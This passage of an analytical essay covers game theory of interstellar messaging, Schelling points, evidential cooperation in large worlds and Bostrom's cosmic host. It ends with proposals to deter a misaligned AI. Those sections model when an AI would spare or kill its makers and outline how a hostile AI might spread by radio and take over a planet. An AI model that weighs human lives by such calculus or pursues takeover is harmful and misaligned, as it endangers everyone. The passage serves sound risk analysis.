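| Choices not linked | 0.6 | 0.84 | 6.0 |
| Players know they choose alike | 0.8 | 0.96 | 6.4 |

The link adds only 0.4 to each payoff, because self-interest is already enough to stop both from always staying silent.

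A link between the players' choices adds much more if being heard does nothing for the sender, as in Zaitsev's one-way communication. Suppose a civilisation gets the 10 only if it hears a message. A lone sender then loses 4 and a lone listener gains 10. Two senders gain 6 each, and two listeners gain nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Players whose choices are not linked never transmit and get nothing, while players who are certain to choose alike both transmit and get 6. Under EDT, players should transmit if the probability that they choose alike is above 1/2 + c/(2v), which is 70% here. The SETI paradox is therefore most serious when senders can't expect a reply.

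The basic model in de Vladar's paper is also a prisoner's dilemma, so listening is always the better choice. If the extra value of two-way communication over merely hearing a signal exceeds the cost of transmitting, a second equilibrium appears in which both transmit. (He says that any extra value is enough, but his payoffs don't support this.) He then adds hostile civilisations, sets the cost of being exploited at ten times that of the Iraq war, and concludes that we should message 10 to 100 of every million stars we search, before allowing for stars without inhabitants. He gets this figure by finding the rate of transmission at which we do equally well whether or not conditions favour transmitting. This is a form of hedging, with the strange result that we should transmit less often as the rewards of contact grow. To maximise our expected payoff in his model, we should transmit either always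 or never, depending on the probabilities.

The value of a link also grows with the number of civilisations. Suppose the earlier volunteer's dilemma has 100 players and a transmitter that can reach them all. Without a link, each player transmits with a probability of about 0.9%, the chance of contact is about 60%, and each player's expected value is 6. With a link, each transmits with a probability of about 5.4%, contact is almost certain, and the expected value rises to about 9.7. Even with the link, any one civilisation will probably stay silent. Linked choices therefore imply that we should follow whichever policy would be best if everyone like us followed it, which may mean that Earth listens rather than transmits.

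### Finding a meeting place

Civilisations that want to make contact also have to settle on a frequency, a time and a target without discussing them. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a solution, now called a Schelling point, which is a choice so obvious that each player expects the others to make it. *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018) defines it as an equilibrium in a cooperative game whose players cannot communicate. In Schelling's example, people have to find each other in New York without having arranged a time or place, and a good strategy is to go to a famous landmark at noon. *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI* (Wright 2020) reports that an American television programme tried this in 2006, and the players found each other within hours, at the Empire State Building and in Times Square.

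Schelling mentioned the search for alien signals. Hydrogen, the most common element, gives off radio waves with a wavelength of 21 centimetres, so radio astronomers anywhere should know that wavelength and might expect others to use it. Guessing the right wavelength matters less than it once did, because equipment at the Green Bank telescope in West Virginia can search billions of frequencies at once. But astronomers still have to choose which part of the spectrum to observe.

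Wright proposes frequencies that depend only on constants of physics. He starts with the Planck energy, which combines the constants of gravity, light and quantum theory, and multiplies it repeatedly by another constant, about 1/137, until he reaches frequencies that telescopes can observe. One is a radio frequency of about 26 gigahertz, and another is visible light with a wavelength of 610 nanometres. But he admits that the recipe is partly arbitrary, because he divides the quantum constant by 2π. Physicists elsewhere might not, just as humans don't always, and they would get different frequencies. The players in New York knew the same landmarks and habits, but we can't count on having much in common with aliens.

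Planets around other stars are obvious targets, and their movements can also help a sender choose when to transmit. *Exoplanets and SETI* (Wright, 2017) describes a proposal to send a signal as the sender's planet passes in front of its star, when distant astronomers may be watching. The signal travels with the starlight, so neither side needs to know the distance. If the sender instead times the signal to reach Earth as Earth passes in front of the Sun from the sender's point of view, one side has to know the distance precisely.

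None of this requires linked choices. A follower of CDT will listen at 21 centimetres if she expects others to transmit there, because matching them is in her own interest. But knowing where to listen doesn't settle who should pay for the transmitter, and Wright notes that these Schelling points are irrelevant if nobody is sending signals meant for us to find.

### Deciding who should transmit

Civilisations could do better still if they could tell from their circumstances which one should transmit. In the two-player game, contact would then be certain and nobody would transmit unnecessarily. One player would get 6 and the other 10, for an average of 8.

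Civilisations could leave transmitting to whichever is older. *What If Everybody Is Listening And Nobody Is Transmitting?*, an article on Space.com, reports that participants in SETI Institute workshops in 1997–99 reached this view and advised against transmitting for at least twenty years. Humans have used radio for about a century in a Galaxy roughly ten billion years old, so any civilisation we detect is very probably older and has probably made contact before. Transmitting is also harder than listening and requires a much longer commitment. Someone who believes that the choices of distant civilisations are linked can accept this rule. If young civilisations everywhere listen and old ones transmit, we can listen now and still expect to hear something, provided that an older civilisation exists and that we would transmit when our turn came.

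Kerins (2020), in *Mutual detectability*, bases the choice on evidence that both sides can measure. He proposes four laws:

1. **Mutuality.** Contact is more likely if each side has evidence that the other may exist.
2. **Symmetry.** If both sides have the same type of evidence, each can judge how good the other's is.
3. **Opportunity.** Both sides should rely on evidence simple enough for the other to recognise and use.
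4. **Superiority.** The side with better evidence of this kind about the other should transmit.

His main example is a planet that transits, or passes in front of, its star. Observers can see Earth transit the Sun only from a narrow band of sky, the Earth Transit Zone. If a planet in that zone also transits its own star as seen from Earth, observers on each planet can study the other's transits.

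Kerins measures the strength of the evidence by how much starlight the planet blocks over a year. Earth blocks about 84 millionths of the Sun's light for 12.9 hours once a year, which gives a score of roughly 84 × 12.9, or about 1,000. For another planet, let L be the star's luminosity, R its radius, r the planet's radius, t the length of a transit and P the planet's year, each as a multiple of the value for the Sun or Earth. The planet's score relative to Earth's is

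S = L × (r/R)² × t/P.

Distance drops out because it is the same in both directions. For planets about as warm as Earth, most of the other effects cancel too. A dim star has less light to block, but it is also small, so a planet covers more of it, and a warm planet orbits close to it and transits more often. Using standard relations between the mass, size and luminosity of stars, Kerins finds that S is roughly L^(2/7) × r². If S is below 1, the planet's inhabitants have better evidence about us than we have about them. The duty to transmit therefore falls on them when the planet's radius, in Earth radii, is below about

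(L/L_sun)^(−1/7).

The threshold is one Earth radius for a star like the Sun, about 1.4 for a star 8% as luminous, and about 0.9 for a star twice as luminous.

For Earth, this usually means listening. Stars heavier than the Sun are about a tenth as common as lighter ones, and small, temperate planets seem more common around dim stars. Kerins thinks thousands of suitable planets may lie in the Earth Transit Zone, and that a survey should look for them so we know where to listen. The two sides usually have unequal evidence, so he expects somebody to transmit even if we never do.

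But of the 74 temperate planets he examined, only K2-155 d, which orbits a dim star about 200 light years away, was in the zone. It scores 3.3 times as high as Earth, so the duty to transmit falls on us. If we transmitted now, a reply could arrive around 2420 at the earliest. Astronomers tend to find the planets with the strongest signals first, so the first candidates we find are likely to be those we are supposed to contact.

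The two sides also have to use similar measures. Suppose K2-155 d has a civilisation much older than ours. Under Kerins's measure we should transmit, while under the age rule they should. If we follow Kerins and they follow the age rule, both sides transmit, one of them unnecessarily. If we follow the age rule and they follow Kerins, nobody transmits. This second mismatch is more tempting, because each side is following the rule that lets it listen.

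Kerins accepts that nothing guarantees a shared measure, but thinks the simplest one is the most likely to be shared. He considers that a civilisation only a century ahead of us might already know of nearly every nearby planet and choose its targets by something else, such as the age of their stars. He argues that such a civilisation has probably stopped searching, so we should plan for civilisations at about our stage. That plan excludes the older civilisations that the SETI Institute's workshops expected to do the transmitting.

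Kerins's claim that better evidence gives a civilisation much more incentive to transmit is also doubtful. A strong transit signal makes a planet easier to study but no more likely to be inhabited. Once astronomers have found a planet and analysed its atmosphere, a stronger signal adds little. The fourth law is better understood as a convention, like a rule about which driver gives way, and we have no evidence that anyone else follows it.

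### Contact without a sender

The paradox assumes that contact requires a deliberate message, which Cortellesi (2020) disputes in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*. He places messages at one end of a range of signs that also includes gases produced by life, industrial pollution and stray radio signals. Planets give off many of these signs by default, so he calls the search "an opt-out, not an opt-in game". In his reworked paradox, searches are bound to fail only if every civilisation suppresses all its signs, as it might in a dark forest. This is much less likely than every civilisation failing to transmit, because staying off the air takes no resources, while hiding an industrial society, let alone a biosphere, would take vast resources.

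Whether unintended signs are enough depends on how far away others can detect them. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculates the greatest distance at which a civilisation with our technology could detect Earth. For radio signals, it assumes an hour's observation with the Square Kilometre Array, a large radio telescope.

| Sign of technology | Maximum distance (light years) |
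|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 |
| Deep Space Network | 65 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4 |

The nearest star is slightly more than 4 light years away, just too far for our phone networks to be detected from there. Signs other than radio can be detected from at most about 12 light years away, roughly a thousandth of the distance for radar. Radar beams are narrow and intermittent, so an observer thousands of light years away would have to be in a beam's path and watching at the right time. Older civilisations might produce stronger signs or have better telescopes.

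To include this in the volunteer's dilemma, let u be the chance that unintended signs lead to contact even if nobody transmits. A message then makes a difference only in the remaining cases, as if contact were worth (1 − u) × v. With v = 10 and c = 4, players without a link stop transmitting once u reaches 0.6, and linked players stop once it reaches 0.8. For civilisations like ours that are hundreds of light years apart, u is probably far below 0.6, so most of Zaitsev's problem remains. He was wrong that the chance of success is zero if nobody transmits, but as Wright notes, the paradox still applies to searches for deliberate signals.

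Cortellesi also argues that it is incoherent to support searching while opposing METI. But in a volunteer's dilemma, a civilisation does best when it listens while somebody else transmits, so one that does this is free-riding rather than contradicting itself. Although the policy fails if everyone adopts it, this gives a self-interested civilisation a reason to transmit only if its choice is linked to the others' choices. And if the choices are linked, a civilisation can already do its part to avoid the reworked paradox without sending a message, because using radar and leaving its cities lit gives it evidence that others don't hide either.

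## Cooperating with distant civilisations without any message

Civilisations in the SETI paradox need transmitters because they want signals from one another. If they wanted something else, they might not need to transmit. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues that we can gain from the choices of civilisations that will never hear from us, as long as we care about what happens where they live. This idea is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

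He begins with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people who reason alike receive the same letter and cannot confer. Each can either take $5 or add $2 to every other player's payoff. Each gets $5 if they all take the money and 19 × $2 = $38 if they all give. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by taking, so a follower of CDT takes.

Suppose that a player's giving raises the probability that each of the others gives by d. A follower of EDT expects to receive an extra 19 × 2 × d dollars if she gives, and forgoes $5. Giving is better if d is above 5/38, or about 13%. With only one other player, giving would never be better, because she could expect at most an extra $2. With a million other players, it would be better if d were above 0.00025%.

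### Four premises

Oesterheld thinks that we are in the position of one of these players. For that to be true, the universe has to be large enough to hold a great many civilisations. Astronomers can observe only part of it, and he cites the cosmologist Max Tegmark's judgement that the simplest and most popular model makes space infinite. Some theories of the early universe also imply vast numbers of civilisations, as does the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Someone who gives all this only a 50% chance should still act mainly as if it were true, Oesterheld argues, because linked choices matter far more if there are many agents. (The reverse holds for someone who cares about average welfare, since one civilisation can shift the average more in a small universe.)

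Trade requires that some of these agents reason as we do but value other things. If all good reasoners came to share the same values, they would already be working toward the same goals and would have little to trade. Oesterheld doubts that good reasoners would all share values, because decision theory concerns how to pursue any goals. Twenty sadists playing to win time to torture someone would have the same reason to cooperate as twenty people playing to win dollars.

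Our choice must also be evidence of what the aliens choose. This is the most disputed premise, since they may reason quite differently from us, but Oesterheld's argument doesn't need the link to be strong or common. He is willing to suppose that 99.99% of agents have no link to us.

Finally, cooperation has to leave everyone better off. For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live in a world where little suffering remains. She can do 1 more unit of good by her own values, or she can build a thriving society of artists and scientists that is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere. Far away, someone who cares only about art lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If each works on what the other cares about, both get more of what they want.

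Cooperation offers no gains for some values. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants as many paperclips as possible and a king in another universe who wants staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. Every ton the queen turns into staples is a ton she can't turn into paperclips, so neither can gain by helping the other. The gains from cooperation are largest when people can pursue several aims at once, or when the first resources spent on a neglected aim achieve the most.

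### Why weak links can be enough

Suppose that helping costs us c, and that there are N similar agents, each of whom gives us a benefit b if it helps. Let d be the amount by which our helping raises the probability that each of them helps. EDT then recommends helping when

N × b × d > c.

With a single other agent, the condition is b × d > c. If that agent makes the same choice as us 80% of the time, it helps with 80% probability when we help and 20% when we don't. The difference, d, is 0.6, so b must be more than about 1.67 times c.

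If N is large, helping can benefit us even when b and d are both tiny. In one of Oesterheld's examples there are a billion similar agents and d is 1%, so our helping is evidence that 10 million more of them help. If each of those does us only a millionth as much good as we gave up (c), we gain ten times c. Agents with no link to us don't affect this result, even if some of them benefit without helping anybody, because they would have behaved the same way whatever we did.

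Multiplying a small probability by a huge number often leads people to take bad gambles that they will almost certainly lose. Oesterheld denies that ECL is like this. If the billion agents decide more or less independently, our helping means that about 10 million more of them will help. Similarly, a box of a million balls, each with a one in a thousand chance of being blue, almost certainly contains some blue ones. He is right if d measures a slight link to each agent. But we might instead set d at 1% because we are only 1% confident that distant choices are linked at all. The expected gain is then the same, but there is a 99% chance that our help brings us nothing.

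These agents can't send us anything and can only change their own part of the universe, so the benefit b has to be something we value happening far away. Someone who wants there to be less suffering anywhere gains if an unreachable civilisation cures its diseases. For someone who wants only a long and comfortable life for herself and her family, b is zero, however large N is. Oesterheld observes that most people would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond but give fairly little to charity, and prefer local causes when they do give, which suggests that b is small for many of us. ECL could therefore benefit us only by making more of what we value exist, and could not protect Earth from a disaster.

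The agents who help us need not be the ones we help. In another of Oesterheld's games, the players stand in a long line without knowing their places, and each may either give $5 to the next player or take $2. Nobody can repay the player who gave to them. But a player who gives can expect that the one before her reasoned the same way and gave too, so she is likely to end up with $5 instead of $2. A powerful civilisation could have a similar reason to spare a weak one that can do nothing for it, because its mercy is evidence that still more powerful civilisations are merciful. A player who learns that she is first in the line loses this reason to give, because there is nobody before her to give her anything.

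### Dividing the gains

Agents who cannot talk must also work out how much each should give to whom. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who own two strawberry cakes and four vanilla cakes between them.

| | Tastes | Owns at first | Could own after a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | Likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla |
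| **Player 2** | Likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla | 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry |
| **Player 3** | Likes both equally | 1 strawberry | 2 vanilla |

The trade makes all three players better off, but so would infinitely many others, and each player has to send her cakes without knowing which trade the other two have in mind.

Oesterheld proposes that all the cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that give each of them the same gain. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that they must all maximise the same weighted sum to capture all the possible gains. But he argues against setting the weights by rescaling everyone's utilities to a common standard, as Oesterheld suggests, because this can leave some agents worse off than without cooperation.

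Treutlein instead models ECL as a bargaining problem, although nobody actually bargains. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains compared with having no agreement. It follows from a few plausible axioms, so it could serve as a Schelling point for agents who have never met.

In his example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, in separate places, and both care about what happens in both places. Alice gets 1 unit of utility for each unit of resources either of them spends on her aims. Spending x units in one place on Bob's aims gives Bob √(2x), so the first few units in each place do him the most good. If each pursues only their own aims, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's aims and the rest on Alice's. Alice then gets about 11.3 and Bob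 about 3.84.

This example assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's values and resources. In his full model, Treutlein drops this assumption and gives each player a type, which covers both values and circumstances. A player knows her own type and has beliefs about how common the others are. Suppose there are two types, and a player thinks that a fraction q of the other players are of the other type. Let G be what she gains when one of them cooperates, and L what she loses when a player of her own type does. If there are very many players, cooperation benefits her when

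q × G > (1 − q) × L.

This corrects the earlier condition, which counted only our own sacrifice as a loss. If our helping is evidence that similar agents help, it is also evidence that agents who share our values devote fewer resources to those values. In a very large universe, their combined sacrifice matters far more to us than our own. Adding more agents of both types in the same proportions can make our own sacrifice negligible, but it can't turn a bad exchange into a good one, because it raises the gains and losses by the same factor.

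The condition becomes harder to meet if our choice is stronger evidence about what agents who share our values do than about what other agents do. This could easily be the case, because agents who share our values may well think like us in other ways too. If the two types are equally common, but our choice is ten times as strong as evidence about our own type, cooperation is worthwhile only if G is more than ten times L.

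The size of the gains also depends on how common players believe each type is. Suppose each player has one unit of resources and believes that a fraction q of the other players belong to the other type. Suppose also that the value of spending on an aim grows with the square root of the amount spent. The Nash solution then gives these results.

| Believed share of the other type (q) | Resources spent on the other type's aims | Gain compared with no cooperation |
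|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

When q falls from a quarter to a tenth, the gain falls to about a ninth of what it was. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease". Each side gives less because it thinks fewer agents of the other type exist, and for the same reason it expects less in return. A player who is certain that everyone shares her type expects no gain from trade. If returns diminish faster than a square root, as logarithmic returns do, the gains shrink more slowly as q falls.

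Treutlein describes when cooperation is rational using the dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In such an equilibrium, the players hold beliefs about how their choices are correlated, and each player's choice has the best expected result given those beliefs. Treutlein proves that an outcome can be a dependency equilibrium if it leaves some players better off, and none worse off, than when all of them pursue their own aims. A great many outcomes meet this condition, so the model shows that cooperation can be rational for agents with suitable beliefs, but not that distant agents have such beliefs.

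A group of agents with compatible values might also do better by cooperating only with each other. Treutlein finds that the Nash solution does not always prevent this. There is always some division that no group would want to leave if each agent's utility is a simple sum of what happens in each place and groups that leave must expect the least favourable response. But the agents would have to find that division without talking, and the others might leave us out.

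Two assumptions behind these calculations may also be false. The first is that the number of agents is finite, but an infinite universe is one of the main reasons to expect so many of them. If similar agents everywhere do an infinite amount of good whether or not we help, we can't use the totals to decide which choice is better. Oesterheld expects that solving this problem would leave most of his conclusions unchanged, but there is no agreed solution. Treutlein also assumes that agents can commit to the compromise once and keep to it as they learn more about their circumstances.

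### Trading partners and shared norms

Acausal trade is more demanding than ECL, because each party has to predict what a particular partner will do. In the usual proposal, each cooperates only if the other does. A then has to work out what B will do, which depends on what B thinks A will do, and so on without end. Computer scientists have shown that two programs able to read each other's code can sometimes escape this loop by proving that they will both cooperate. ECL avoids the problem by relying on similarity. A player in Hofstadter's game doesn't need to study the other nineteen, because she can roughly predict their reasoning from her own.

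Treutlein regards ECL as the special case of acausal trade that humans might manage, and thinks the rest is probably feasible only for superhuman AI. He also doubts there is a sharp line between the two. An alien's situation will resemble ours without matching it, so to know what our choice implies about the alien's, we have to work out its reasoning while it tries to work out ours. Still, someone who hopes to offer a distant AI something in return for sparing its makers needs to know a good deal about that AI, whereas someone who practises ECL can help others without identifying any of them.

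Some contributors to LessWrong think it is a mistake to look for one-to-one deals. A civilisation could instead work out what a great many others would endorse and act on that, giving them all a reason to reward it. It would not need to simulate any of them. With a short argument about what reasoners in general would accept, it could allow for others following the same argument without getting caught in an endless loop of modelling one another. On this view, moral philosophers have been doing something similar for centuries.

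They think the norms most likely to be widely shared concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Very different beings can easily recognise such boundaries, which makes respecting them a natural Schelling point. Under these norms, aliens should ask for our consent before visiting Earth, and anyone we allow to influence our beliefs should give us only true and helpful ones. A civilisation could also refuse harmful trades and so influence what others come to accept.

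Other contributors reply that civilisations might merge all their values into a single sum, as Oesterheld proposes, instead of settling on norms. They add that many of the parties may be misaligned AIs, whose preferences are harder to guess than those of evolved beings. Even if shared norms exist, knowing them doesn't make anyone follow them. Humans often break their own norms about boundaries, and those who argue for shared norms don't expect AIs to discover and obey them automatically.

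In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) applies a similar idea to building superintelligence. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have the most influence over the universe as a whole. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a computer simulation we live in. He thinks such a host probably exists, since any one of these groups would qualify and an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

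The host may care about places it does not control, and could still influence them. Suppose it predicts our behaviour and, if we behave well, does more of what we value in its own region. If we know this, we have a reason to behave well. The host's members could coordinate in the same way, which might produce cosmic norms. Bostrom thinks we could have moral as well as prudential reasons to respect these norms. Similarly, a traveller sharing a sleeping compartment may have reason to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if she is strong enough to close it.

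Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a good cosmic citizen, meaning modest, cooperative and willing to follow the host's norms. The host might want us to build one, because a superintelligence could work out the norms and would have the power to act on them. He therefore suspects that the host would dislike delays that greatly raise the chance that we never build one.

His case that powerful beings exist somewhere is much stronger than his case that they agree on anything. He accepts that the members of the host might be in conflict, and that we know little about what they want. Many possible hosts would welcome a cooperative AI, so his advice on that point is fairly safe. His advice about delays depends on more specific guesses. For instance, a host that already had plenty of trading partners might prefer us to take as long as we need, because rushing could give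 it a hostile neighbour.

Neither proposal gives us much reason to broadcast. Beings that can predict our behaviour well enough to reward it don't need a radio message, and if we live in a simulation, its operators can already see what we do. A broadcast could inform beings that cannot predict us, but only if they were close enough to receive it.

### Is sending a message a cooperative act?

Nearly all the agents relevant to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) live where no signal from Earth will ever arrive, many because space is expanding too quickly for one to reach them. ECL doesn't require a signal, because our choice is equally strong evidence about what a distant civilisation does whether or not it ever learns of us.

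More generally, Oesterheld argues that in ordinary cooperation people benefit from being seen to help, because others reward what they notice, and someone who can easily fake helping may do even better. In ECL, the other agents do not observe us, so appearing to help brings no such reward. If we announce our goodwill and do little else, that is evidence that similar agents do the same. A broadcast declaring that humans wish to cooperate with the universe would therefore contribute almost nothing to this cooperation unless it benefited someone.

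A broadcast might still do good, for example by warning young civilisations about avoidable dangers. But linked choices multiply harm as well as benefit. Suppose each broadcast has a one in a million chance of saving a civilisation and a two in a million chance of destroying one, perhaps by starting a war. If our transmitting is evidence that 10 million more civilisations transmit, we should expect ten more rescues and twenty more disasters. ECL gives us no reason to transmit until we have some idea whether rescue or disaster is more likely.

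Broadcasting also competes with ways of helping that don't require a transmitter. Because we know little about what distant agents value, Oesterheld recommends actions that would be useful whatever their values are. These include promoting moral reflection and cooperation on Earth, studying ECL itself, and making sure that future AI systems reason well about decision theory, since they will be better than we are at working out what others want. He also suggests giving more weight to widely shared concerns, such as preventing suffering, than to local ones, such as loyalty to a nation. ECL is a minor topic even among people who take such ideas seriously. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) produced some of the research on it, but according to CLR's *Overview*, it is not currently a research priority there.

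A message could give the few civilisations in range information that ECL otherwise lacks about what its partners value. Oesterheld considers two ways the values of evolved beings might be distributed. If they are spread fairly evenly over a compact range, an agent can guess roughly and still benefit somebody, but if they fall into small clusters with nothing in between, a guess that is slightly off may benefit nobody. A recipient that knew of only one other intelligent species would learn a lot from a second, and could better guess the values of beings that neither of us can reach. For the same reason, we would learn more of use to ECL by receiving a message than by sending one.

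The recipient would have to believe the message's description of our values. A sender that wanted a larger share of any compromise could exaggerate how strongly it cares about its aims, or describe only the most appealing ones. The radio and television signals that already leave Earth might be better evidence of human values than a composed greeting, because the people who made them weren't trying to impress another civilisation.

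A message could also describe how we make decisions. Recipients might then learn that beings who accept the argument for ECL exist on at least one other planet, which should raise their estimate of N. If the message contained the full program of an AI that governed Earth, a sufficiently advanced recipient might be able to predict that AI well enough for acausal trade. The recipient would need some assurance that this program really governed Earth and that nobody had changed it since the message was sent.

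Telling the recipients what we have decided is less helpful. Oesterheld imagines a player in Hofstadter's game who is about to post her answer when a postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will take the money. Her choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so she loses her reason to give, and she would lose it even if he had predicted that all 19 would give. Similarly, a recipient that already knows what humans chose can no longer treat its own choice as evidence about ours. One message from Earth would make little difference, since the recipient still wouldn't know what countless other civilisations had chosen, but the effect would grow if everyone announced their choices. Agents could avoid this problem by committing to cooperate before they hear from anyone.

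Announcing one's power could do similar damage. Oesterheld suggests that civilisations might conceal themselves so that none of them knows who is the most powerful. As long as a strong civilisation thinks that it may have superiors, it has a reason to spare weaker ones. If every civilisation announced its power, the most powerful would learn that it had no superiors and would lose that reason, unless it had already committed itself to mercy. Staying silent may therefore be the cooperative choice for a civilisation near the top. A message from Earth would reveal little, because it would show only that a weak civilisation exists, which strong ones presumably already assume.

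People could also publish everything such a message might contain. An account of what humans value would be useful to any AI on Earth that later practised ECL on our behalf, and the AI could read it even if no one had transmitted it into space.

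## Messages meant to influence an AI on Earth

Since 2022, contributors to LessWrong have proposed three broadcasts that might protect people from a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its makers want. The usual example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which kills everyone because people are in the way. All three messages address aliens, but much of the hoped-for benefit would come from the AI, which might treat humans better if it thought aliens could one day hold it to account.

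### Three proposals

In June 2022, MSRayne (2022), in *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens that don't exist yet*, proposed sending out everything we know about alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The message would contain as little as possible about how to build AI. It would also contain a pledge about what an aligned AI from Earth would do if it met another AI while spreading through space:

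- If the other AI is not aligned with its own makers, ours will fight it.
- If the other AI is aligned, but its makers knew of the pledge and did not make it themselves, ours will still fight.
- If the other AI is aligned and its makers did make the pledge, ours will share the universe with it.

Fighting could mean war, or filling space with whatever the enemy most dislikes. The rule against aligned AIs that haven't joined is meant to prevent free-riding, because their makers would otherwise be protected by everyone else's pledges without contributing.

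The message would benefit humans if they later lost control of their own AI. That AI would expect to meet aligned AIs that had pledged to attack it, and might change its goals to give its makers some of what they want. MSRayne agrees that this is a kind of acausal coordination, but adds that somebody still has to send the message.

*Why not use active SETI to prevent AI Doom* (RomanS, May 2023) made the simpler suggestion of calling for help. RomanS argued that if AI is going to kill us anyway, we lose nothing if hostile aliens hear us, and kind ones might save us. RomanS estimated that renting the Arecibo Observatory for a year would cost about $8 million, although its telescope had collapsed in 2020.

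Whether this is a good bet depends on how likely we are to die without it. Let D be the chance that AI kills everyone if nobody sends a message. Let a be the chance that a message brings rescue in that case, and b the chance that it brings a fatal attack on people who would otherwise have survived. Sending is worthwhile if

D × a > (1 − D) × b.

One reader answered that anyone who puts D below 99% should expect more harm than good. That is right only if an attack is about 99 times as likely as a rescue. If they are equally likely, D only has to be above 50% for the expected good to outweigh the harm. RomanS replied that nobody knows what proportion of civilisations would do us more harm than good.

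But rescue is unlikely in any case. If the helpers travel at 90% of the speed of light and must arrive within ten years of the transmission, they have to live within 4.7 light years, which leaves only the Alpha Centauri system. Another reader accepted that there was no time for a rescue but gave a different reason to send the message. The signal would reach any star before the AI did, so aliens might know that the AI could be hostile. The AI would know this, and if it wanted good relations with them, it might use a small share of its resources to appear friendly.

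In November 2025, James Miller and Alexey Turchin developed this idea in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*. (Turchin, who posts as avturchin, also co-wrote the study with Denkenberger on the risks of contact.) Their message would warn aliens that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI, and advise them not to run any program or build any machine described in a signal from Earth until they have verified who controls the planet. It could also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it has treated its makers well, and promise that humans will do the same for any AI the aliens create.

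They expect the warning to have several benefits. Aliens already watching Earth might treat us more gently, an AI might find a takeover less attractive, and an AI that did take over would have a reason to give people decent lives. The warning would also show other humans how serious the danger is. They would send it at quiet times from existing transmitters, such as those of the Deep Space Network.

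### When would an AI spare its makers?

Let p be the probability, in the AI's estimate, that it will face observers who know how it treated its makers and will reward or punish it accordingly. Let L be what it stands to lose if it has treated them badly, and c the cost of sparing them. It should spare them if

p × L > c.

A broadcast changes the AI's decision only if it raises p × L from below c to above c. It makes no difference to an AI that already has enough reason to spare us, or to one that is far from having enough.

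An AI that expected to fill the Galaxy would give up only about one star in a hundred billion by leaving us the Solar System. If it stood to lose a tenth of the Galaxy by killing us, it should spare us as long as p was above one in ten billion. To justify killing us, it would need to be extraordinarily confident that nobody was out there, so a broadcast would hardly matter.

But people might be dangerous to keep. If there were a 1% chance that they would build a rival AI that took everything, sparing them would reduce the AI's expected total gain by about 1%. With L still a tenth of that total, p would have to be above 10% for the AI to spare them. A broadcast would save us if it raised p from 9% to 11%, but not if it raised p from 2% to 4%.

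A broadcast seems unlikely to raise p by that much. The AI faces consequences only if it meets another civilisation, which then finds out what it did and cares enough to act. Suppose the AI gives each of these steps a 10% chance, given the ones before it, so that p is 0.1%. A message can't make aliens exist, but it might persuade those who receive it to act. If 1% of the civilisations the AI might meet receive the message, and receiving it raises a civilisation's chance of acting from 10% to 50%, p rises only to 0.104%. Even if all of them received it, p would be 0.5%.

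L may also be small. A LessWrong contributor who thinks a misaligned AI might spare us admits that alien AIs might care about our fate only as much as governments care about how other countries treat animals. Australia, for example, objects to Japanese whaling but still trades with Japan.

### What could an AI lose in a war?

To estimate how much an AI would have to fear, MSRayne assumes that it fills a sphere that expands at a steady speed, so its resources grow with the cube of the time since it set out. An AI that has expanded for twice as long as another therefore has eight times the resources. If each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to its resources, the older AI has an 8/9 chance of winning. MSRayne infers that even the older AI should be willing to give something up to avoid the 1/9 chance of destruction.

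This doesn't follow if the winner takes everything. Suppose the older AI holds 8 units of resources and the younger holds 1. After a war, the older AI has all 9 units with probability 8/9 and nothing otherwise, which averages 8 units, the same as before. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible on average therefore loses only what the fighting destroys. The threat is stronger against an AI that would rather be sure of keeping some of its territory than gamble for all of it.

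Civilisations that learned about alignment from our message would also pose the least threat to a misaligned AI from Earth. Suppose the AI leaves Earth at 90% of the speed of light just as the message is sent, and the recipients build their own AI as soon as the message arrives and expand at the same speed. When the two meet, the AI from Earth has been expanding for 19 times as long as theirs, however far away the recipients live. By the cube law, it holds 19³, or nearly 6,900, times their resources. Civilisations that built their own AI earlier, without our help, would pose a greater threat.

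These meetings could also be millions of years away. If an AI values each year 0.001% less than the year before, a loss in a million years matters about 1/22,000 as much to it as the same loss today. MSRayne suggests making our AI as patient as possible so that distant punishments still matter to it. But the plan is meant for an AI whose makers failed to set its goals, and they may not be able to set its patience either.

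### Warnings about harmful signals

Miller and Turchin's warning assumes that an AI could spread by radio. Turchin describes how in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*. The AI first builds a beacon to attract astronomers' attention. A second, weaker signal uses pictures to teach them a simple language, then gives the design of a basic computer and a program to run on it. Bait, such as cures for disease or power over rival nations, persuades someone to run the program. The program is a small AI that improves itself, takes over the planet and turns it into another transmitter.

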